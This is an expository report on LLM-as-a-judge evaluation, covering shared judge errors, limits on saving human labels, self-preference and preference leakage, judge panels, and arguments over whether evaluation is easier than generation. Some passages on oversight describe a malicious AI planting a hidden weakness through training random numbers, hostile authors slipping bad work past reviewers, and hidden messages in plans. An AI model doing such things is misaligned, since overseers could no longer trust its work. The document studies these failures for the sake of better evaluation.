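To accept a judge's verdicts only on questions it can solve, one needs the correct answers to find out which questions those are. Anyone who has the correct answers can give them to the judge instead. Qwen2.5-32B judged correctly on 71.0% of the problems it had solved when it had no help, and on 94.5% of all the problems when the correct answers were in its prompt.

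## Judges no better than the model they judge

When a company tests its strongest model, it may have no stronger model to use as a judge. The judge is then often an older model, another model from the same company, or the tested model itself. In these cases, the judge's average accuracy matters less than whether it makes mistakes on the same questions as the tested model.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two judges mark the answers without reference answers, and each gives the right verdict on 80 of them. One judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, while the other judge shares the model's false beliefs and so is wrong about exactly the 20 answers the model got wrong.

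| | Judge with independent errors | Judge with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Right verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Model's score | 68% | 100% |

The score of 68% is too low but still useful. A judge that errs at random on 20% of answers scores a model with accuracy *a* at 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so better models get higher scores. The other judge would give 100% to any model that shared all its mistakes, however many there were.

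Shared mistakes can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two better models answer correctly every question that the second judge does, and one is right on 85 questions in total and the other on 90. The judge rejects every answer that differs from its own, so the weaker model scores 95% and the stronger one 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when the judged models are right wherever the judge is. They also used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark the ten leading models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Llama was 79% accurate, but its scores had poor predictive validity because they ranked the models badly out of order. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, kept the models in almost exactly the right order.

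### How many human labels a judge can save

A small sample of human labels can correct a judge's bias as well as reveal it. If a judge accepts 90% of a model's answers, but its acceptance rate on the sample is 8 points higher than the humans' rate, the corrected score is 82%.

The correction works whatever caused the bias, but its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels for that model's answers. If verdicts are plentiful and the correction gives them the best possible weight,

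labels needed with the judge = labels needed without it × (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the human labels, they account for a share ρ² of the variance in those labels and reduce the number of labels needed by the same share. With a correlation of 0.6, 640 labels give the same precision as 1,000 labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better when scores are yes-or-no and the items to label are chosen at random.

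Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can save at most half of the labels. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge assesses 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, which makes ρ² about 0.44 and reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 556.

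A judge saves far fewer labels when it shares the model's errors. In the table, the judge with independent errors would reduce the labels needed from 1,000 to about 735, while the judge with the same errors as the model would save none. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes all of the model's mistakes and some of its own, it can save at most one label in nine on two-option questions. For a judge that is 80% accurate, their formula gives a maximum saving of 12 labels in 1,000.

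A judge can also agree with the ground truth often without reducing the number of labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge is correct on 82% of answers, and its acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but just as many labels are needed because its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right.

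The limit applies to estimating a model's average score, not to choosing the best of several answers, and it assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the verdicts contain half as many mistakes as the model's answers, the maximum saving rises from half to three quarters. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helps, but the limit of one half still holds for the standard correction method.

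In experiments with models from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's verdicts saved less than half even when it judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

A smaller saving can still be worthwhile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the judge is accurate and the model is right about half the time. Comparing models is riskier because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, a correction may not suit both models equally well. In the example at the start of this section, applying the correction for independent errors to the score of 100% would give the model an accuracy of 133%.

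### Similar models and lenient verdicts

A judge can overrate a model without sharing all its mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are by how often they choose the same answer, beyond what their accuracies would predict. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Nine judges then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers.

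As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judged models, the judge's scores correlated with the model's similarity to the judge after the researchers controlled for multiple-choice accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

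This is a failure of discriminant validity, since a score meant to measure accuracy partly measures resemblance to the judge. The judge may accept similar models' mistakes because it makes the same ones, without recognizing or favouring those models. The evidence is correlational, though, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control for the accuracy of written answers, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in quality.

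Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, using another company's model as the judge will offer less protection.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges should cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the judges make different ones. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as averaging

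*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated this number for several panels that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did so for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated the correlation between repeated verdicts from the same model. The last row of the table applies the formula to their figures.

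| Panel | Verdicts per item | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Yang and colleagues: one Qwen3 model, sampled repeatedly | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.05 |

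The three leading models were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, far more often than the open models, but they shared more of their errors. Among six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40), so mixing companies did not seem to reduce the overlap.

Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, every judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would seem to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the open judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference.

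Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference 79% of the time. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%.

Panels were little or no more accurate than their best single judge. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though Kohli identified the best judge from the same results. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

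Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge from 46.3% to only 48.2% by taking five votes instead of one. This is a poor test of panels, because majority voting does not help judges that are right less than half the time, even if their errors are independent. Their results across all panels of repeated votes are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 points, while those that used the measured correlation were off by less than 1. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

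Mixing stronger and weaker judges makes their errors more independent, but the weaker judges also make more errors. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open ones, which gave the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three LLM judges repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Most of these errors were on items where the human raters disagreed, so some may not have been clear mistakes. But on all seven datasets with rating scales, the judges agreed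 with one another more than with people. Agreement between two such judges is therefore weak evidence of convergent validity.

### Preference for a model's own answers

Researchers often measure self-preference by how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A judge that does so 80% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better that often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate the two by subtracting a "gold" judgment of the same answers from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answers 8 on average and the gold judgment is 7, the estimated bias is 1 point. For open-ended text, however, the gold judgment may come from other language models.

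Questions with known answers provide a firmer standard. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, where a model's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful otherwise.

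Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, that choice was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. For example, if a model's answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs and the other answer is correct in the remaining 4, it might choose its own answer in 95 of the 96 and in 3 of the 4. Then 95 of the 98 times it chooses itself, or 97%, it is right, but it misses three quarters of its own errors.

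Those missed errors need not be favouritism, since a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, so only the 19.3-point difference counts as self-preference.

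Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remaining 10.4% is an average of widely varying results. Some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which lowers the average. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the original effect remained in factual knowledge, mathematics and coding, though the mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions.

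The dispute is therefore mainly about causes. Favouritism is a failure of discriminant validity, because the score depends on who wrote the answer. A judge that accepts wrong answers equally often, whoever wrote them, lacks convergent validity with the correct answers. In both cases, a company that has a model judge its own answers will miss many of the model's errors. But if the cause is a falsehood that both the judge and the judged model have learned, hiding the author's name will not help, and neither will switching to another judge that has learned the same falsehood.

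More recent results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so recognizing a name is an unlikely cause. However, the comparison cannot separate favouritism from a judge's agreement with its own medical opinions. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency for leading models to be more lenient towards their own model families.

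### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it, a bias called preference leakage. Developers often train one model on text or labels produced by another. If the model that produced them, or a closely related one, later acts as the judge, it may reward habits that the trained model picked up from that data. Leaving the judge's own answers out of the comparison does not prevent this, because the trained model can have a different name and come from a different company.

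An experiment could detect leakage by training one copy of a model on answers from model X and another copy on answers from model Y, then using both X and Y to judge the two copies. Suppose X picks the copy trained on X's answers in 60% of pairs, while Y picks it in only 45%. Answer quality cannot explain the 15-point difference, because both judges compare the same answers. Some of the difference could still come from X and Y applying different standards in general, so the researchers would also need to compare how they judge models trained on neither one's answers.

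Leakage would mainly harm discriminant validity, since the scores would partly reflect where the training data came from. Goel and colleagues did not test how shared training data affects judges' scores, but their results make this harm plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers is likely to pick up some of its mistakes.

Shared sources can also make a judge look more valid than it is. The study of Jev included a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, whose training code uses labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the study's LLM judges was GPT-5.6 Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, so any agreement between Luna and the Decider is weaker evidence that either is right. The Decider was also trained on human labels from HelpSteer2, one of the study's datasets, and on that dataset it matched the human ratings more often than any of the three LLM judges did.

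## Arguments that evaluation is easier than generation

A company that uses a model to judge answers from an equally capable model is betting that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. If so, the judge may be wrong less often than the model it judges, and it could save more than the half of the human labels that Dorner and colleagues set as the limit for weaker judges. People often state the idea as a general rule, but they use it for at least four different claims:

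- For some problems, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one.
- For most problems that people care about, evaluating work is easier than doing it.
- A given person or model evaluates work at some task more accurately, or with less effort, than it does the task.
- Evaluating stays easier even when the author is trying to get bad work accepted.

Using an LLM as a judge depends on the claim about a given model being true. Training a model on the judge's scores also depends on something close to the claim about hostile authors, because training can reward flaws that the judge misses. But the strongest evidence is for the claim about some problems, which does not imply any of the others.

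### Sudoku, P and NP

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?" is in NP because a correctly completed grid proves the answer is yes.

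Checking a completed Sudoku means confirming that it matches the clues and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once, which takes 27 × 9 = 243 look-ups. A puzzle with 30 clues has 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways to fill the other 51 cells, though a good program rules out nearly all of them without trying them and solves a newspaper puzzle in a moment. On a 100 × 100 grid, checking still takes only 30,000 look-ups, but every known solving method is impractically slow on some puzzles.

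Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer itself does not need a proof. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP). According to the Harvard lecture slides *Proofs and Computation* (2023), if P = NP, "You get whatever you wish", provided you can verify that you have it.

Whether P equals NP was still unknown in June 2026, when the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that nobody had a viable approach to the problem. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. The only general way theorists know to handle them is to simulate them, and they know that simulation cannot settle the question.

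Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that evaluation is easier than generation in general. It would mean that for some problems in NP, no algorithm is fast on every input. Typical inputs might still be easy, and many tasks people give to language models are not in NP.

Mathematical proof is the example closest to real intellectual work. A proof may take years to find, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. The problem of deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is in NP.

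Getting a proof into that form can be a large part of the work. The post on Computational Complexity describes a failed attempt in June 2026 to get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even the elementary fact that P is closed under complement (if a question is in P, so is its opposite). A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which is a matter of content validity. Most text given to an LLM judge has neither a formal statement of what it should achieve nor a proof that it does.

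### Leike's five areas

Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation for most problems in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's plans for alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike wants AI systems to do much of it while people evaluate their work with help from other models. If evaluation is easier than generation, people with this help have an advantage over a model that is about as capable as the ones helping them.

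The table gives Leike's reasons in five areas. The last column adds what the evaluator has to go on in each.

| Area | Leike's reason | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems | Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and for many problems no known algorithm finds solutions as easily as it checks them. | An exact test |
| Sports and games | Spectators can tell who is ahead, though few could play as well. | A scoreboard, or pieces that anyone can count |
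| Consumer products | Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one. | The product in use, and other buyers' reviews |
| Jobs | Employers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it, yet promotions and firings are not random. | The results of the work |
| Academic research | Reviewers spend hours on papers that took months, and they mostly agree. | The paper |

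In the first four areas, the evaluator has more to go on than the work itself. A football fan, for example, can read the score without understanding tactics. An LLM judge that checks a summary against its article is in a similar position, but one that assesses an answer without a reference has only the text. Research, the fifth area, is therefore the closest comparison for a judge without a reference.

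Some of the examples also come from cases already selected for being easy to evaluate. Leike says that evaluation is easier than generation in any sport worth watching, but people would not watch a sport in which they couldn't tell who was winning. For jobs, Leike argues indirectly that if assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. This shows at most that assessments are worth their cost, which they could be even if they were often wrong, and Leike does not claim that they are accurate.

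Leike admits that products are sometimes hard to evaluate. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot measure the ingredients without a laboratory, and the market is full of low-quality supplements. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay about his disagreements with the researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth predicts that a close study of almost any household object would reveal faults that the buyer never noticed but would have paid to avoid. A commenter reports that learning more about popular products has instead mostly revealed clever design. Neither offers data, and participants in the discussion that follows concede that collecting it would take substantial resources.

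### Agreement between reviewers

Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where pairs of committees independently reviewed the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees made the same decision to accept or reject on 77% of the papers.

Leike does not give the acceptance rate, which matters because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Suppose that each accepted a quarter of 100 papers:

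| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 13.5 | 11.5 | 25 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 11.5 | 63.5 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Random decisions at these rates would agree on 62.5% of papers, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.625) / 0.375 ≈ 0.39. Each committee would have rejected 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Kappa would be 0.28 at a 20% acceptance rate and 0.45 at 30%, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate.

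Leike calls the committees' agreement incredibly high and compares it with the 70% to 80% agreement among people who label data for OpenAI. If those people were choosing between two answers that won equally often, 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.54, well above the committees' kappa. Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight, but doesn't explain the calculation. If the figure includes all the papers that neither committee rated that highly, it may mean very little, because two committees that each gave this rating to a random 3% of papers would agree 94% of the time.

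All these figures measure reliability, not validity. By Spearman's formula, if a committee's decisions have a reliability of 0.39, their correlation with the quality of the papers can be at most √0.39 ≈ 0.62. The true correlation would be lower if both committees shared a taste for fashionable topics.

Leike anticipates part of this objection and claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. But reviewers' opinions define success at that task, so the claim is little evidence that they recognize good research. Leike argues more convincingly that agreement no better than chance would have counted against the claim, so better agreement should count for it. This is fair because agreement is necessary for validity, but agreement is only weak support for the claim.

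Leike adds that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers face the same difficulty, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. That would be a bad outcome, but this is not evidence that evaluation is easier. People also accept arguments with hidden flaws, so their being convinced is poor evidence that they have evaluated the work correctly.

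### Leike's exceptions

Leike lists several tasks for which evaluation is harder than generation. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell without the key whether scrambled data contains one. In both cases the author has something the evaluator lacks, either a practised hand or a key.

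A hostile author can create the same imbalance on purpose. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would find nothing wrong in the training code. Code is also much harder to evaluate if the reviewer cannot safely run it. Leike suspects that rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

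An honest author may know things that are hard to pass on. Leike discusses a hypothetical model that predicts how drugs affect the body but cannot explain its predictions. People could not tell whether its drugs were safe without running trials, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. In cases like this, Leike would reject work that comes without evidence, even though some of it will be good. A judge of factual accuracy could follow the same rule and reject every claim without a source, but its scores would then partly measure how well authors cite their sources.

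### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that using P and NP to show that evaluation is easier than generation begs the question, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

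Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. Generation is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But verification is impossible in general, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

A commenter replied that this confuses ordinary cases with borderline ones. A person who is asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the person checking can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

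This works as long as the evaluator knows which cases are doubtful. Another comment points out that a hostile author would look for bad work that seems obviously fine. On this view, reviewing a paper is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The reply is that authors do not avoid every error either, and that delegation often requires only a reasonable chance of catching a fraud.

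People who argue that verification is easy also point out that evaluators can get help. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once a person or another model has pointed it out. One commenter looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks when shown them. The objection is that we would rarely notice the cases in which even a correct explanation fails to convince us. That is true of debates whose answers can't be checked independently, but someone who claims to have found a security hole in software can prove it by using it to break in.

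Confirming flaws in a text does not establish that it has no others. If a model finds a new problem each time the author fixes the last one, the evaluator never learns when to stop. A comment in the thread connects this to co-NP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a proof that is easy to check. "Is this plan free of hidden messages?" resembles such a question, because one hidden message proves that the answer is no, while a "yes" may have no short proof. How much this matters depends on the text. A judge can check each claim in a five-sentence summary against the article, and can easily confirm a critic's report that the summary says $14 million instead of $40 million. It cannot check everything that a large program might do in the same way.

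### What counts as generating

The most technical reply to Wentworth is about proof systems, which are ways of proving that the answer to a question is "yes". Its author grants that within one fixed system, proofs may be easier to generate than to verify. But suppose an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A second system can then leave the proof blank and have the verifier run that algorithm, which makes verifying in the second system no harder than generating in the first. So when people can choose the proof system, verification is never harder than generation.

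This reasoning applies even to halting. A prover can show that a program halts by stating how many steps it takes, and the verifier can then run it for that many steps. This check always finishes, while a search for the number never ends if the program runs forever.

Wentworth and the reply mean different things by generation, so their arguments don't contradict each other. In Wentworth's example, the generator may write any program that halts, while in the reply it is given a particular program and must determine whether that program halts. Judging an LLM's answers resembles both cases. The question is fixed, but the LLM can usually choose among many acceptable answers, and the judge must assess the chosen answer without a proof. Most judging is therefore closer to Wentworth's example.

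Many everyday tasks do not fit either version. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. The commenter places this task outside NP because nobody can write down a test for it. Another commenter objects that it isn't a computational problem at all, because it has no exact definition. The objection seems right, and it also applies to a judge asked to score "helpfulness". Until somebody defines helpfulness, there is no fact about whether checking it takes more or less computation than achieving it.

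### The number of acceptable answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain how the relative difficulty of verification and generation depends on the number of correct answers. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that can produce it can verify other answers by comparing them with its own. Verification is then no harder than generation, apart from the work of recognizing the same answer in different words. Generation can still be harder than verification, since a model that can only verify might have to test one candidate after another to find the correct answer.

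More correct answers make generation easier. If *S* is the set of all possible answers and *A* is the set of correct ones, someone who picks answers at random and verifies each will need on average

|*S*| / |*A*|

attempts. For the Sudoku with 51 empty cells and one solution, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁸. If one answer in 20 is acceptable, it is 20. Chandak and colleagues compare this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, although its exact edge may be hard to define.

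The limits of a model's knowledge matter more when it judges than when it writes. A model explaining why some bridges needed repair can keep to what it knows about rust and traffic. A model judging such explanations may have to assess a claim about metal fatigue, even if it knows nothing about the subject. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay makes this point, saying that authors can stay within the part of a field they understand, while verifiers have to deal with whatever they receive.

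Verification can be easy even when there are many correct answers. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit shows whether a number is odd. In other cases verification is harder. It is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure can be much harder. How hard it is to judge an answer therefore depends on how complicated the line between good and bad answers is, and for essays or advice that line may be very complicated.

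Chandak and colleagues also show that choosing the correct answer from several options is easier than verifying an answer. A judge that can verify answers can also choose between them by testing each in turn. The reverse may not hold, because a judge can learn to choose by relying on the guarantee that one option is correct, which is missing when it sees a single answer. Success on pairs of one right and one wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a judge can score answers one at a time.

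### Wei's conditions for easy verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei accepts in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking is not easier than doing for every task. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about equally hard to do and to check. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Checking every fact in an essay may also take longer than writing it.

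Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests can replace a slow reading of code. Chandak and colleagues found that, on difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek v3's verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement with the truth of 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it compared them with the correct answer. Someone has to produce the key or the tests first, though, so preparation only moves part of the work of evaluation to an earlier stage.

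Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training AI. The last column of the table applies them to an LLM judge that scores helpfulness.

| Condition | Meaning | LLM judge of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. | Often not met |
| Speed | Checking takes seconds. | Met |
| Scale | Many solutions can go through the check at once. | Met |
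| Low noise | The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely. | Unknown until someone validates the judge |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions to the same problem. | Met, unless most scores tie |

An LLM judge makes evaluation fast and scalable whatever its scores measure, but that does not make evaluation easy. The conditions that concern validity are those about truth and noise, and replacing a human rater with a faster model does nothing to satisfy them.

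Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the five conditions, which holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei notes that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so this evidence has the same weakness as the argument from NP, in that it comes from problems people chose because they were easy to check.

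Programming tasks can appear to meet the conditions and still be hard to evaluate. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site protects its users' passwords. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, contends that verification has become harder than generation. It argues that any automatic check is only a proxy for the user's intent, that users rarely specify their intent fully, and that training widens the gap between the check and the intent.

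### Learning to verify without learning to generate

The arguments so far compare tasks. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove a result about language models themselves. They study a kind of reward model that scores an answer by how much more likely training has made the model to write it. If π₀ gives the probabilities before training and π those after it, the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

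*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where β is a fixed positive number. Because a higher score means a higher probability of writing the answer, it might seem that such a model can recognize correct answers only if it learns to write them.

Razin and colleagues prove that this is wrong. A model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if

probability of a correct answer after training ≤ probability before training × exp(δ/β)

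Multiplying only the correct answers' probabilities by exp(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, makes every correct answer score exactly δ more than every incorrect one. This is because the score depends on the change in probability, not on the probability itself. If δ/β is 5, the multiplier is about 148. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would then verify answers perfectly, but it would still be useless as a generator because it would write a correct answer at most about once in 6.7 million attempts.

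They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires looking up whether each link exists, but finding a valid one is hard if P ≠ NP. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which only one was a valid cycle. On new networks, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, but it could not generate any valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

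This is a clear counterexample to the premise that telling correct answers from incorrect ones takes the skill needed to produce them. It gives only limited support to the claim that models are generally better at evaluating than at generating. The theorem shows that a good verifier can be a bad generator, but not that training will usually produce such a model. The experiment covered a model trained specifically to verify one task that has an exact test of correctness.

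### From problems to trained models

Checking a completed Sudoku takes 243 look-ups, but this does not by itself show that a given model judges completed grids more accurately than it completes them. To conclude that, one must also assume that the model has learned a sound way to check such answers and uses it when asked for a verdict.

Evaluation is not always easier than generation, even for a model that has the relevant knowledge. In Sun and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B worked out the right point on a graph and then, as a judge, approved a wrong one. A model may also have memorized the solution to a well-known problem without learning how to check a different solution. It would then be better at solving the problem than at judging solutions to it, however easy the check is.

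Wei's law, if correct, gives a reason to expect such failures. When a task is easy to check automatically, developers can use the check to reward a model for solving it. This improves the model's answers, but a program does the checking, so the model gets no direct practice at judging. The training may even make the model a worse judge, as it did when Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct solutions. A model's ability to solve may therefore catch up with its ability to judge, or overtake it, on the tasks that are easiest to verify.

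## Experiments on evaluating and generating

Raw accuracy can make a model look better at judging answers than at producing them, because a coin toss gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong. Suppose a model answers 40% of open questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 60% of other answers. If it tosses a coin whenever it does not know the verdict, it knows only 20% of the verdicts (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6), which is half the share of open questions it answers correctly. Some published comparisons look quite different after this correction.

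### A common scale

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, start from the share α of candidate answers that are wrong:

score = (1 − α) × P(accept a right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer)

They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.90, so a judge that scores 0.93 is left with only 0.03 after the subtraction. In their experiments α is 0.5, so the score before the subtraction is the average of the two probabilities, known as balanced accuracy.

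After the subtraction, judging and answering are still on different scales, because at α = 0.5 a perfect judge gets 0.5 and a perfect solver gets 1. Doubling the result gives a perfect judge a score of 1 as well. A balanced accuracy of 60% becomes a corrected judging accuracy of 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 20%, the same figure as in the coin-toss calculation.

The difficulty of a multiple-choice test depends on the wrong options, and no formula corrects for this. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". In a summarization test in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well on both versions.

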